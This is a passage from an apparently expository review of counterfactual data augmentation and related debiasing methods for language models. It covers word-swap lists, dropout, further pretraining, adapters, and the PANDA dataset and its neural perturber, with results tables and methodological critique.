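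This is encouraging but modest, and parts of the table are puzzling. Replacing names with others of the same gender lowered the score for treated names as much as opposite-gender replacement did, even though it should leave gender associations intact. Random replacement also worked better than opposite-gender replacement, which should work best judging by counts alone. If 90% of the names in some context are female, adding opposite-gender copies brings the share to 50%, whereas adding random copies brings it only to 70%. Something other than balanced counts must explain the result, perhaps that random replacement makes names less informative. The scores come from one training run per condition, so chance may also have contributed.

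### Dropout, a remedy without a word list

Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step so that the model cannot rely too heavily on any one connection. Developers normally use it to prevent a model from memorising its training data, but Webster and colleagues thought it might also weaken associations between words. They trained the public BERT on ordinary Wikipedia text for another 100,000 steps, with more dropout than usual. They also added a little dropout to ALBERT, whose developers had used none.

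Adjusting dropout in BERT lowered the Winogender correlation further than CDA did, to 0.10, and reduced DisCo's names score from 3.4 to 0.7, without needing a word list. It was much less effective on STS-B. It also hurt task performance more, as coreference F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.88 and STS-B accuracy became unstable. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of dropout, because the researchers tried several settings and reported the one with the lowest correlations.

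In BERT, dropout may have beaten CDA on the Winogender correlation partly because the dropout model was worse at coreference. In ALBERT, where the added dropout was mild, accuracy fell by no more than 0.01. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) later tested both methods on a wider range of models.

### Do stereotypes come back during fine-tuning?

Task data also contain stereotypes, so a model could relearn during fine-tuning what swapping had removed. To check, Webster and colleagues tracked gendered correlations in three versions of BERT (public, CDA and dropout) during fine-tuning on STS-B. The correlations generally rose as the models learned the task, but stayed lower in the CDA and dropout models than in the public one.

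They then repeated the fine-tuning with some of BERT's 24 layers frozen, so training could not change them. The more layers they froze, the more the result depended on pretraining. The CDA model was as accurate as the public model however many layers they froze, and had the lowest correlations of the three. The dropout model lost accuracy when most layers were frozen, which suggests that the extra dropout had removed useful features along with the stereotypes.

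This is good evidence that a change made in pretraining can survive fine-tuning, at least on this task. But the STS-B test relies on the words "man" and "woman", which are central to the swap dictionary. The slope on Bias-in-Bios, also measured after fine-tuning, was no lower for the CDA models than for the public ones. Later researchers questioned more generally whether lower bias scores carry over to applications.

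### What a word list misses

Some errors come from words with several meanings. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, ran Hall Maudslay and colleagues' program on a biography of a woman who "received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy". In the output, a man received "his Spinster and Mistresses". The program's dictionary also lacked "herself", and rule-based swapping gets pronouns wrong in other ways too.

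Other errors come from the word pairs themselves. Hall Maudslay and colleagues observed that a program that turns "manager" into "manageress" treats "manager" as a word for men, although it has long applied to both sexes. The swap may strengthen the association it is meant to remove. The program also misses spelling variants that aren't on the list, such as "mum" when the list has only "mom", and words such as "breastfeed" and "uterus" have no counterpart to swap in.

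A list of pairs also allows for only two genders. None of these experiments rewrote text about men or women to be gender-neutral or about non-binary people. Webster and colleagues noted that changing "the man who pioneered the church" to "the person who pioneered the church" would require a different kind of list.

Race and age are even harder to swap, because English has no equivalent of "he" and "she" for them. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggested that their method of pairing names might extend to race, since psychologists use names to signal it. They expected suitable pairs to be hard to find, and knew of no one who had tried.

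## Further training of existing models on swapped text, since 2021

Few researchers have the computing resources that Webster and colleagues used to pretrain BERT Large on swapped text. In *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021) judged that most organisations could not pretrain a gender-neutral model from scratch. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) called training from scratch "computationally prohibitive". Most researchers since 2021 have therefore downloaded a public model and continued its pretraining on a small swapped corpus, which can take a few hours on one graphics card.

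Further training an existing model on swapped text is a different experiment from pretraining on swapped text. The treated model differs from the public one because it has seen swapped sentences and because it has had extra training, usually on a narrower range of text than before. Either difference could change its bias or its performance. When Srivastava and colleagues further trained DistilGPT2, a small autoregressive model, on unswapped Wikipedia articles, its preference for stereotypes on StereoSet's race and religion items fell from 60.2% to 57.3%.

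Most of the papers lack a third model trained for just as long on the same text without the swaps, which researchers need to isolate the effect of swapping. But the treated and untreated models start from the same weights, so chance in the original pretraining run matters much less than it did when Webster and colleagues compared their BERT with the public one.

### Four models and three kinds of bias

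*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, by Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, reports the broadest test. They took 10% of English Wikipedia, added swapped copies of its sentences, and trained BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on the result for 2,000 steps of 512 sequences each. They made separate versions of each model for gender, race and religion. The gender list has dozens of word pairs, but the other two have only six triplets each, such as black/caucasian/asian and church/synagogue/mosque. Applied literally, the race list would also change words that don't refer to race, such as "black" in "black car".

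The table shows each bias score before and after CDA. SEAT scores are average effect sizes, where 0 is neutral. For StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, 50 is neutral. Meade and colleagues scored CrowS-Pairs by the probability of the words that differ within a pair, while Nangia and colleagues used the words that the sentences share, so their CrowS-Pairs figures are not comparable.

| Bias and measure | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
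|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: SEAT | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.62 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.88 | 0.11 → 0.48 |
| Gender: StereoSet | 60.3 → 59.6 | 59.9 → 55.9 | 66.3 → 64.4 | 62.7 → 64.0 |
| Gender: CrowS-Pairs | 57.3 → 56.1 | 48.1 → 49.2 | 60.2 → 56.3 | 56.9 → 56.9 |
| Race: SEAT | 0.62 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.53 | 0.31 → 0.32 | 0.45 → 0.14 |
| Race: StereoSet | 57.0 → 56.7 | 57.5 → 53.2 | 61.7 → 61.0 | 58.9 → 57.3 |
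| Race: CrowS-Pairs | 62.3 → 56.7 | 62.5 → 45.4 | 63.6 → 63.8 | 59.7 → 60.7 |
| Religion: SEAT | 0.49 → 0.34 | 0.43 → 0.31 | 0.13 → 0.25 | 0.38 → 0.14 |
| Religion: StereoSet | 59.7 → 58.4 | 60.3 → 58.7 | 64.3 → 64.5 | 63.3 → 63.6 |
| Religion: CrowS-Pairs | 62.9 → 60.0 | 60.0 → 46.7 | 60.0 → 59.1 | 62.9 → 51.4 |

Of the 36 scores, 25 moved towards neutral, 10 moved away and 1 stayed the same. Many of the changes are too small to mean much. RoBERTa's fall of 3.8 points on the gender part of CrowS-Pairs amounts to 10 sentence pairs out of 262, and GPT-2's fall of 11.4 points on religion amounts to 12 pairs out of 105.

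The results also depended on the measure. BERT's gender bias fell slightly on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs but rose on SEAT. GPT-2 did not improve on any gender measure. None of its six SEAT gender tests was significant before treatment, but three were afterwards.

### How much of the change came from swapping

The survey contains something close to the missing control. To test dropout as a remedy, Meade and colleagues also trained each model on ordinary, unswapped Wikipedia for the same 2,000 steps, with more dropout than usual. They repeated both treatments with three random seeds and reported the StereoSet results for each. These are the figures for gender:

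| Model | ss: public | ss: CDA | ss: unswapped, more dropout | lms: public | lms: CDA | lms: unswapped, more dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.28 | 59.45 ± 0.16 | 60.27 ± 0.55 | 84.17 | 83.21 ± 0.11 | 83.14 ± 0.09 |
| ALBERT | 59.93 | 56.86 ± 1.39 | 57.35 ± 0.91 | 89.77 | 78.30 ± 1.20 | 77.51 ± 0.58 |
| RoBERTa | 66.32 | 63.99 ± 0.41 | 66.24 ± 0.08 | 88.93 | 88.83 ± 0.16 | 88.84 ± 0.17 |
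| GPT-2 | 62.65 | 64.02 ± 0.26 | 63.06 ± 0.26 | 91.01 | 90.41 ± 0.06 | 90.44 ± 0.03 |

The language modelling score, lms, fell by almost the same amount whether or not the text was swapped. The further training probably caused the loss, although extra dropout may have happened to lower each model's score as much as swapping did. ALBERT lost 11 or 12 points either way. Its bias scores fell more than those of the other models, probably because the training damaged it.

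Swapping had a clear effect on RoBERTa's stereotype score (ss), which ended up about two points lower than with unswapped text. BERT's score changed by less than a point, and GPT-2's was about one point worse with swapping than without.

Swapping explains little of GPT-2's apparent success on race and religion. The model's average SEAT score for religion was 0.138 after CDA and 0.134 after training on unswapped Wikipedia text. On the religion part of CrowS-Pairs, it scored 51.4 after CDA, an 11-point improvement over the public model, and 52.4 after training on the unswapped text.

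### GLUE scores and rival methods

Meade and colleagues then fine-tuned the gender versions on all nine GLUE tasks, three times each. CDA changed the average score from 77.7 to 77.5 for BERT, from 79.1 to 78.1 for ALBERT, from 81.3 to 81.0 for RoBERTa and from 73.0 to 74.2 for GPT-2. They concluded that debiasing does little harm to performance on such tasks, and suggested that fine-tuning lets a model relearn what the task requires.

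The averages include WNLI, a pronoun task that has only 71 validation examples and on which all the models score around or below 50%. Without WNLI, BERT and RoBERTa gained about 0.4 points, GPT-2 gained 1.5 and ALBERT lost 1.1. Most of GPT-2's gain came from CoLA, the grammar task, where it rose from 29.1 to 37.6, and most of ALBERT's loss came from RTE, where it fell by 5.9 points. Apart from ALBERT, the models show no sign of a loss, though three runs on small tasks cannot rule out a loss of one point. Nobody ran GLUE on the race and religion versions.

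The survey also compared CDA with three methods that leave the model's training alone:

- SentenceDebias estimates a direction for gender, race or religion in the model's sentence vectors and subtracts it.
- Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) trains a classifier to detect the group from the vectors, removes the information the classifier used, and repeats.
- Self-Debias prompts the model to produce discriminatory text, notes which words become more probable, and makes those words less probable in the real output.

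| Gender versions | BERT: ss | BERT: lms | BERT: GLUE | GPT-2: ss | GPT-2: lms | GPT-2: GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 60.3 | 84.2 | 77.7 | 62.7 | 91.0 | 73.0 |
| CDA | 59.6 | 83.1 | 77.5 | 64.0 | 90.4 | 74.2 |
| Dropout | 60.7 | 83.0 | 76.3 | 63.4 | 90.4 | 73.2 |
| INLP | 57.3 | 80.6 | 76.8 | 60.2 | 91.6 | 73.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 59.4 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 56.1 | 87.4 | 72.6 |
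| Self-Debias | 59.3 | 84.1 | n/a | 60.8 | 89.1 | n/a |

Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest method because it lowered the StereoSet scores of BERT and GPT-2 for all three kinds of bias. But it only adjusts the model's output probabilities, so it can't be used on a model that will be fine-tuned. SentenceDebias gave GPT-2 its lowest gender score, but more than doubled its perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 30 to 65. It also pushed GPT-2's score on the religion part of CrowS-Pairs to 35, well past neutral. CDA did less harm to the models than most of the other methods, but was often among the least effective at reducing bias.

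### Forgetting

A network that trains on new material can lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Fatemi and colleagues suspected that training on small gender-balanced corpora caused this. They collected Wikipedia sentences that mention a profession, added gender-swapped copies, and trained RoBERTa on the resulting 6.1 gigabytes for 100,000 steps. RoBERTa's original pretraining used 160 gigabytes of text from many sources.

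RoBERTa's average on eight GLUE tasks fell from 86.5 to 80.2 after further training on swapped text. As a control, which most other studies left out, the researchers repeated the training on the same sentences without swapping. They also tested their own method, GEEP, which freezes the model and trains only new word vectors for 303 professions, about 0.2% as many parameters as the full model has. In the table, MRPC is a paraphrase task and MNLI is a large entailment task.

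| Task | Public RoBERTa | All parameters, unswapped | All parameters, swapped | GEEP, unswapped | GEEP, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 64.1 | 40.2 | 38.9 | 59.6 | 50.5 |
| RTE | 78.4 | 66.4 | 60.2 | 73.1 | 68.7 |
| MRPC | 91.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 89.8 |
| STS-B | 90.7 | 89.5 | 88.3 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| SST-2 | 95.4 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| QQP | 91.8 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
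| QNLI | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| MNLI | 87.7 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Average | 86.5 | 81.4 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 83.3 |

About five of the six points that RoBERTa lost came from the further training itself, and a little over one came from swapping. Two-thirds of the loss from swapping came from RTE, where six points correspond to about 17 validation examples. Tasks with plenty of fine-tuning data hardly changed, since a model can relearn them from that data.

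With GEEP, swapping lowered scores by 1.8 points on average and by nine points on CoLA. Swapping introduced some grammatical errors, which may explain part of the drop on CoLA. Fatemi and colleagues found no such errors in a sample of 500 sentences, but in a larger sample they saw that when a rare word like "spinster" was missing from the program's list, it changed the pronoun but not the noun.

Meade and colleagues saw no such collapse in RoBERTa, probably because they trained on one twenty-fifth as many sequences and did not restrict the corpus to sentences about professions. In Fatemi and colleagues' experiment, the GLUE average fell as training continued, from 82.7 after 20,000 steps to 80.7 after 50,000. In a shorter experiment with BERT, 10,000 steps of training on swapped text lowered the average only from 82.0 to 81.3.

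The evidence that bias fell is mixed. For BERT, the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" across the 303 professions shrank from 0.44 to 0.16 when all parameters were trained, and to 0.13 with GEEP. For RoBERTa, Fatemi and colleagues treated higher Winogender accuracy as a sign of less bias. Accuracy rose from 50.9% to 57.3% with full training and to 64.5% with GEEP. But each sentence offers two candidates, so the public model was little better than guessing, and a model can improve on that just by getting better at sentences about professions. Winogender scores for the unswapped versions could have settled the question, but the researchers reported only GLUE scores for those versions.

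### Changing a fraction of the parameters

Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, also froze the model and trained small additions to it. Their most effective addition was the adapter, a small module inserted into each layer. The adapters for reducing gender bias had about 304,000 parameters, less than 0.3% of the number in BERT or GPT-2. They also tried prefix tuning, which adds trainable vectors to each layer's attention mechanism, and prompt tuning, which adds them only to the input.

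They trained on a fifth of a swapped Wikipedia for two epochs, with five random seeds. The gender results were as follows, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text:

| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet ss | StereoSet lms | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, public | 57.25 | 60.28 | 84.17 | 5.2 |
| BERT, all parameters | 56.11 ± 2.15 | 56.43 ± 0.72 | 84.22 | 5.5 |
| BERT, adapters | 51.68 ± 0.52 | 56.04 ± 0.43 | 84.97 | 4.9 |
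| GPT-2, public | 56.87 | 62.65 | 91.01 | 29.7 |
| GPT-2, all parameters | 55.88 ± 1.27 | 61.88 ± 0.55 | 90.24 | 81.8 |
| GPT-2, adapters | 52.29 ± 1.13 | 60.33 ± 0.46 | 90.87 | 35.3 |

CDA worked better here than in the survey by Meade and colleagues, where it raised GPT-2's stereotype score, so the direction of its effect on GPT-2 depends on the details of training. Full training almost tripled GPT-2's perplexity but lowered its lms by less than a point. Evidently, even a badly degraded model can tell a sensible word from a nonsensical one, which makes lms a poor check on performance.

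Race and religion need more careful swapping because each has more than two groups. If a sentence mentions both Muslims and Christians, the program must not turn both into Jews, and it must treat all the words for one group alike. Xie and Lukasiewicz had the program reassign all the groups in a sentence at once, and added two randomly chosen reassignments of each sentence to the training data.

The results were still poor. On the religion part of CrowS-Pairs, BERT's score rose from 62.9 to 65.3 with full training, 68.0 with adapters and 83.1 with prompt tuning. GPT-2's fell from 62.9 to 54.9 with full training, but its StereoSet score for religion rose. On race, adapters lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 62.3 to 57.2 but raised its StereoSet score from 57.0 to 59.1. Xie and Lukasiewicz blamed the race and religion word lists, which are shorter than the gender list and contain more ambiguous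 words.

Xie and Lukasiewicz tested factual recall in the models further trained on gender-swapped text by having them fill in blanks and counting how often the right answer was among the ten most probable words. On facts about people's lives, such as where they were born, BERT fell from 28.7% to 22.0% with adapters and 21.4% with full training, while GPT-2 rose from 10.9% to 14.1% and 15.1%, respectively. These are single runs without a control trained on unswapped text, so the additional training on Wikipedia could explain the gains, and forgetting could explain the losses. GLUE would not have detected either change. Xie and Lukasiewicz also fine-tuned models on WinoBias, but they started from the public versions, so that experiment does not test whether the effect of swapped pretraining lasts.

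### A dialogue model

In *RedditBias*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) worked with DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges. They searched Reddit for remarks that link a group to a stereotype and had annotators mark the biased ones. The groups were Jews, Muslims, Black people, women, and gay, bisexual and transgender people. The collection has about 1,200 biased phrases for most groups and about 2,000 for women.

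Barikeri et al. (2021), who introduced the RedditBias dataset, applied counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) only to biased phrases from Reddit. For "that Muslim is dangerous", they added "that Christian is dangerous", and trained DialoGPT on both for two epochs. The model thus learned to apply the insult to both groups equally instead of unlearning it. To measure bias, they used a t-test to compare the model's perplexity on held-out phrases and their swapped versions.

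DialoGPT was significantly biased only against Jews and Muslims, and after CDA neither bias was significant. On race, gender and sexual orientation, where the model had no significant bias, CDA and the three other methods in the study tended to push it toward the reverse stereotypes. For example, it came to associate "nurse" with fathers and "criminal" with white people. The training is one-sided by design, because every original phrase is about the disadvantaged group and every copy is about the dominant one.

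DialoGPT performed about as well after CDA as before. On a task that involves tracking what a customer has asked for, its F1 was 0.944 before CDA and between 0.946 and 0.948 after. Its METEOR score, which measures how similar generated replies are to human ones, was 6.75 before and between 6.64 and 6.77 after. The swapped corpus had only 720 original phrases for most groups, so the model had little opportunity to forget what it had learned, and the result is weak evidence of what larger amounts of swapped text would do.

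### Better counterfactuals, 2024 to 2026

Some of the damage may come from the swapped text itself. Tokpo and Calders used a small version of GPT-2 to measure how natural such text is. The model's perplexity on a set of online biographies was 56.6 for the originals, 59.8 after swapping words and names, and 72.8 after swapping words alone. Even perfect swapping would raise perplexity a little, because a model with stereotypes assigns lower probability to text that contradicts them.

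Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, used a larger model to improve the swapped text. Their method has four steps:

1. A program swaps the gendered words in sentences from a corpus of news commentary.
2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an autoregressive model with eight billion parameters, rephrases each swapped sentence and adds context.
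3. A filter removes the 30% of sentences about which the model under treatment is most uncertain.
4. That model trains on the rest.

The filter uses semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about meaning rather than wording. The researchers sample several rephrasings of a sentence x and group those that imply each other. They add up the probabilities within each group C₁, …, Cₙ to get p(Cⱼ | x), and calculate

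SE(x) ≈ −(1/n) × sum of log p(Cⱼ | x) over the n groups.

A high value means that the probability is spread over many different meanings.

They tested five models: BERT, a smaller version of it called DistilBERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and T5, which processes its input like BERT and generates text like GPT-2. The table shows the gender results for two of them.

| Model | StereoSet ss | CrowS-Pairs | lms | icat |
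|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, public | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 | 63.96 |
| BERT, ordinary CDA | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 | 56.71 |
| BERT, context-aware CDA | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 | 66.48 |
| GPT-2, public | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 | 57.04 |
| GPT-2, ordinary CDA | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 | 59.39 |
| GPT-2, context-aware CDA | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 | 66.01 |

Ordinary CDA lowered BERT's language modelling score (lms) by 11 points and GPT-2's by eight, far more than in the earlier studies. Training length is a likely reason, as the bias scores took 75 to 85 epochs to settle. Context-aware CDA reduced StereoSet bias slightly more than ordinary CDA and lowered lms by only 1.2 points for BERT and 2.2 for GPT-2, although Parihar and colleagues describe language modelling performance as preserved.

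They also fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on three GLUE tasks. Context-aware CDA was more accurate than ordinary CDA on QNLI, and as accurate or slightly more so on RTE and SST-2. On the extrinsic bias tests, it did better than ordinary CDA only for BERT on sentence similarity, and otherwise did about as well. They did not train a version on rephrased but unswapped sentences, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better counterfactuals and how much from a larger model's fluent prose.

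Two other recent papers use ordinary CDA. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) continues the pretraining of masked models on news sentences that contain a gendered pronoun or name and one of 60 occupations, along with gender-swapped copies. The bias experiments use the same 60 occupations, so they do not show whether the effect extends to other jobs. Srivastava and colleagues studied differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that a model reveals little about any one person's data. The noise made DistilGPT2 more biased, and adding swapped sentences counteracted the increase in gender bias.

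### What carries over to pretraining from scratch

These experiments probably overstate how much pretraining on swapped text hurts performance. A model that sees swapped text from the start has no earlier knowledge to forget, and its corpus can be as varied as any other. Judging by Fatemi and colleagues' control, swapping accounts for a little over one point of the six-point GLUE loss. That smaller figure is therefore a better guide to pretraining, although it comes from one narrow corpus. The experiments could also understate the harm, because a public model learned grammar and facts from clean text before it saw any mistakes in the swapped sentences, whereas a model pretrained on swapped text would see them throughout its training.

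The same experiments may understate the effect on bias, because the further training was so short. Meade and colleagues used 2,000 steps, one five-hundredth of the million that Webster and colleagues used for BERT. With 50,000 steps, Sellam and colleagues got a clear reduction on Winogender. The survey's weak results for BERT therefore don't rule out a larger effect from full pretraining, at least for gender. For race and religion, the problem is the word lists, and more training on badly swapped text would not solve it.

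The evidence is weakest for autoregressive models. CDA raised GPT-2's StereoSet gender score in one study and lowered it in two others, and none of these studies pretrained an autoregressive model on swapped text from scratch. The largest model to which any of them applied CDA, Llama-3.2-1B, has about a billion parameters, and Parihar and colleagues did not test it on any downstream task.

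## A neural model that rewrites demographic references, 2022

In the experiments on further training, word lists worked better for gender than for race, and none of the experiments covered age. Qian and colleagues therefore stopped using lists for the rewriting. They paid people to rewrite almost 100,000 short texts by hand and trained a neural model, the perturber, on the results. They then used the perturber to rewrite RoBERTa's pretraining text and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the rewritten text.

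### Where word lists fail

The English pronoun "her" corresponds sometimes to "him" and sometimes to "his". Qian and colleagues give a sentence that needs both: "unfortunately for her, I recently changed her schedule". A program that always replaces "her" with "him" produces "changed him schedule", and one that always uses "his" produces "unfortunately for his". Part-of-speech tags, which Lu and colleagues used, can help a program choose the right pronoun.

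Singular "they" is harder because the verb has to change too. Replacing only "he" in "he already is thinking about starting a Turkish breakfast" produces "they already is thinking". Adding pairs such as "he is" and "they are" to the list would not help, because "already" separates the pronoun from the verb.

Some words for race are also words for colours, so a simple word swap can turn "a white shirt" into "an Asian shirt". It can also make both pieces black in "the white pawn attacked the black bishop".

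Developers have often dealt with such cases by leaving them out. *Dynaboard* (2021) describes a platform for evaluating language systems that swaps demographic words in test data. Its developers wanted a gender-neutral version that deleted "male" and "female", but half the uses of those words in one dataset were nouns, and deleting a noun breaks the sentence. They dropped the idea, and they changed race only through first names. Swapping names can also cause errors, such as changing the restaurant "Red Robin" to "Red Kayla", so the program skips texts in which it recognises a familiar named entity. With these restrictions, the word list was fairly accurate, and a spot check found problems caused by explicit gender words in only 3 of 122 sentences.

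### PANDA, a dataset of human rewrites

Qian and colleagues' Perturbation Augmentation NLP Dataset (PANDA) contains 98,583 pairs, each with an original snippet and a version in which someone changed one demographic attribute.

| Axis | Attributes | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Man; woman; non-binary or underspecified | 70.0% |
| Race or ethnicity | Asian; Black; Hispanic; white; Native American, including Alaska Natives; Pacific Islander, including Hawaiians | 14.7% |
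| Age | Child (under 18); young (18–44); middle-aged (45–64); senior (65 and over); adult of unspecified age | 14.6% |

Gender is by far the most common demographic axis because gendered pronouns appear so often. Within each axis, the attributes are roughly balanced. Names count as demographic words, but words like "surgeon" and "pink" do not, because perturbation is meant to break their association with gender.

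The snippets come from books, Wikipedia, film reviews, and datasets for question answering and entailment. To find suitable ones, a program calculated

perturbability(s) = (m₀ × named entities in s + m₁ × listed words in s) ÷ length of s

where m₀ and m₁ are adjustable weights and the list contains 785 demographic words and names. This step still relied on a word list, but only to find text for people to check.

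Over five months, 524 English-speaking workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk processed the snippets in three stages, with a different worker at each stage:

1. The first worker marks the words that reveal someone's gender, race or age. This also weeds out snippets that the program selected by mistake.
2. The second worker assigns an attribute to each marked word, for example "woman" to "she".
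3. The third worker sees one marked word and a target attribute, and rewrites the snippet with as few changes as possible. For a text about "king james" and "his second wife", the instruction is to change "king" and all references to him from man to woman, including the name if appropriate.

A group of 163 workers with a good record handled the harder texts, such as long Wikipedia passages. Some tasks had no single right answer. When asked to make "Malcolm" African American, some workers changed the name and others kept it, and Qian and colleagues accepted both.

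### How good the rewrites are

Qian and colleagues measured agreement on entailment sentences that more than one worker had rewritten. On average, 73.7% of the rewrites of a sentence matched the most common version exactly, and 94.8% of individual words matched. The word-level figure overstates agreement, since most words in a rewrite are copied from the original. Exact matching somewhat understates it, because two workers can choose different names and both be right.

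Four experts then audited 300 snippets, with two experts checking each. Qian and colleagues reported how often at least one expert found a problem and how often the two agreed. These figures are enough to calculate how often both experts found a problem.

| Problem | Found by at least one expert | Found by both |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or incorrect rewrite | 25.7% | 9.7% |
| Wrong word marked in stage 1 | 18.7% | 6.7% |
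| Typo or unnatural wording | 18.0% | 5.3% |
| Text left unchanged by mistake | 3.7% | 0.3% |

The experts also counted changed facts, such as Queen Victoria becoming King Victor, which raise a separate question.

The most common mistake was changing only some of the references to a person. In a long passage about a medical student, a worker changed one pronoun and produced "In her second year he neglected his medical studies". Another worker was asked to rewrite a woman as a man but made her non-binary instead. In stage 1, workers often marked nationalities such as "Australian" as races. Qian and colleagues judged the dataset to be of relatively high quality and argued that the model could learn even from incomplete rewrites. They removed 43 examples in which the change had created a new slur or cast a historically oppressed group as the oppressor.

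Between a tenth and a quarter of the rewrites were incomplete or incorrect, depending on whether one expert's objection is enough to count a rewrite as flawed. A model trained on these rewrites may learn the same mistakes.

### How the perturber works

The perturber is a fine-tuned version of BART, a pretrained model that reads a text and generates a new one. It has 24 layers and 406 million parameters, and fine-tuning it on PANDA took about four hours on eight graphics cards. The model learns

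P(s̃ | s, w, a)

which is the probability of a rewritten text s̃, given the original text s, a selected word w and a target attribute a. The input is a single string containing the selected word, the target attribute, a separator and the text.

Meta's *The Perturber*, the documentation for the public version, includes these examples, shortened here. Meta trained the public version separately, with the same settings.

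| Selected word | Target | Original | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| his | woman | Jack … his love for the sport … all men around him | Jackie … her love for the sport … all men around her |
| his | non-binary | Jack … his love for the sport … all men around him | Jack … their love for the sport … all men around them |
| Alice | man | Alice was a doting mother, loving girlfriend … | Alan was a doting father, loving partner … |
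| child | senior | The young child is naive … | The elderly person is naive … |

In the first example, the only selected word is "his", but the model also changes Jack's name and the later "him". It leaves "all men" unchanged because that phrase refers to other people. A program that looks up one word at a time cannot make this distinction. The third example is less exact, since "girlfriend" should have become "boyfriend", not "partner".

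The perturber uses greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Qian and colleagues found that this worked as well as beam search, a slower method that tracks several candidate texts at once. They also tried a different model, T5, which did slightly better on some measures but was 16 times slower. Speed mattered because they had 160 gigabytes of text to rewrite.

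The evaluation compared the perturber's output with human rewrites, using two rule-based tools as baselines. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the human version, and ROUGE-2 does something similar with pairs of words. Edit distance is the number of word changes needed to turn the output into the human version, so lower is better.

| System | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | Edit distance |
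|---|---|---|---|
| Perturber | 86.7 | 90.9 | 5.20 |
| AugLy | 80.6 | 87.2 | 7.88 |
| TextFlint | 72.3 | 78.3 | 9.25 |

One test sentence begins "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek". The perturber changed it correctly, AugLy produced "kiss him friends cheek", and TextFlint changed nothing.

All the scores are high because most of the text stays the same in any rewrite. Qian and colleagues did not report a score for returning the original text unchanged, so it is hard to tell how much of the 86.7 reflects successful rewriting. For comparison, human rewrites of the same entailment sentence had an average BLEU of 92.9 against each other.

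The baselines are also fairly weak. *AugLy* (Papakipos and Bitton, 2022) is a library of more than 100 ways to alter audio, images, text and video, designed mainly to test whether models cope with the edits people make online. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is another general toolkit for testing robustness. Neither team set out to produce pretraining text. The comparison shows that the perturber beats these two off-the-shelf tools, but it did not include Hall Maudslay and colleagues' name-swapping program and does not show how much better the perturber is than the best word lists.

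### Neural rewriting without human examples

Tokpo and Calders later trained a rewriter for gender without paying anyone to write examples. They started with the output of Hall Maudslay and colleagues' program and used one model to find words that looked out of place and another to replace them. They then discarded texts whose gender had not changed and fine-tuned BART on the rest.

A classifier judged that 99% of the new model's outputs on online biographies had the intended gender. When Tokpo and Calders skipped the correction steps and trained on the raw output of the word-swapping program, the figure fell to 66%, so the quality of the examples evidently matters a great deal. The new model no longer turned a "Bachelor" of Science into a "Spinster", but in the same biography it changed a Bachelor of Nursing into a "Master", an error unrelated to gender. It also handles only men and women.

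Since then, general-purpose models have made a specially trained perturber less necessary, at least for gender. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), researchers instructed Llama-3-8B to swap the gender in medical texts, "making no other changes".

### Algorithm 1, step by step

The perturber needs to know which word to change and what to change it to. Qian and colleagues' Algorithm 1 makes these choices. It takes a set of snippets, a dictionary of demographic words, and a list of permitted changes from one attribute to another. It starts with an empty new dataset and does the following for each snippet s:

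1. Make a copy of s, and start an empty set K of possible changes.
2. Find every word in s that is in the dictionary.
3. For each of these words, add to K one entry for every other attribute on the same axis. "Lady", for example, adds two entries: change to man, and change to non-binary.
4. Pick one entry from K at random, with equal probability.
5. Give the perturber the snippet, the chosen word and the chosen target.
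6. Add the result to the new dataset.

The new dataset has as many snippets as the old one. If a snippet contains no listed word, K is empty and the snippet presumably stays unchanged, so a dictionary still determines which snippets the perturber rewrites.

Step 3 leaves out the person's current attribute, so the algorithm always selects a different one. Qian and colleagues do not calculate how this affects the balance of a corpus, but a simplified case illustrates it. Suppose that each of the earlier 100 sentences about nurses, 90 with "she" and 10 with "he", is a separate snippet about one person, and that gender is the only axis. Of the 90 "she" sentences, 45 become "he" and 45 become "they". Of the 10 "he" sentences, 5 become "she" and 5 become "they".

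| Procedure | "she" | "he" | "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Algorithm 1 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Replacement with any of the three, including the current one | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Original plus both alternatives | 100 | 100 | 100 |

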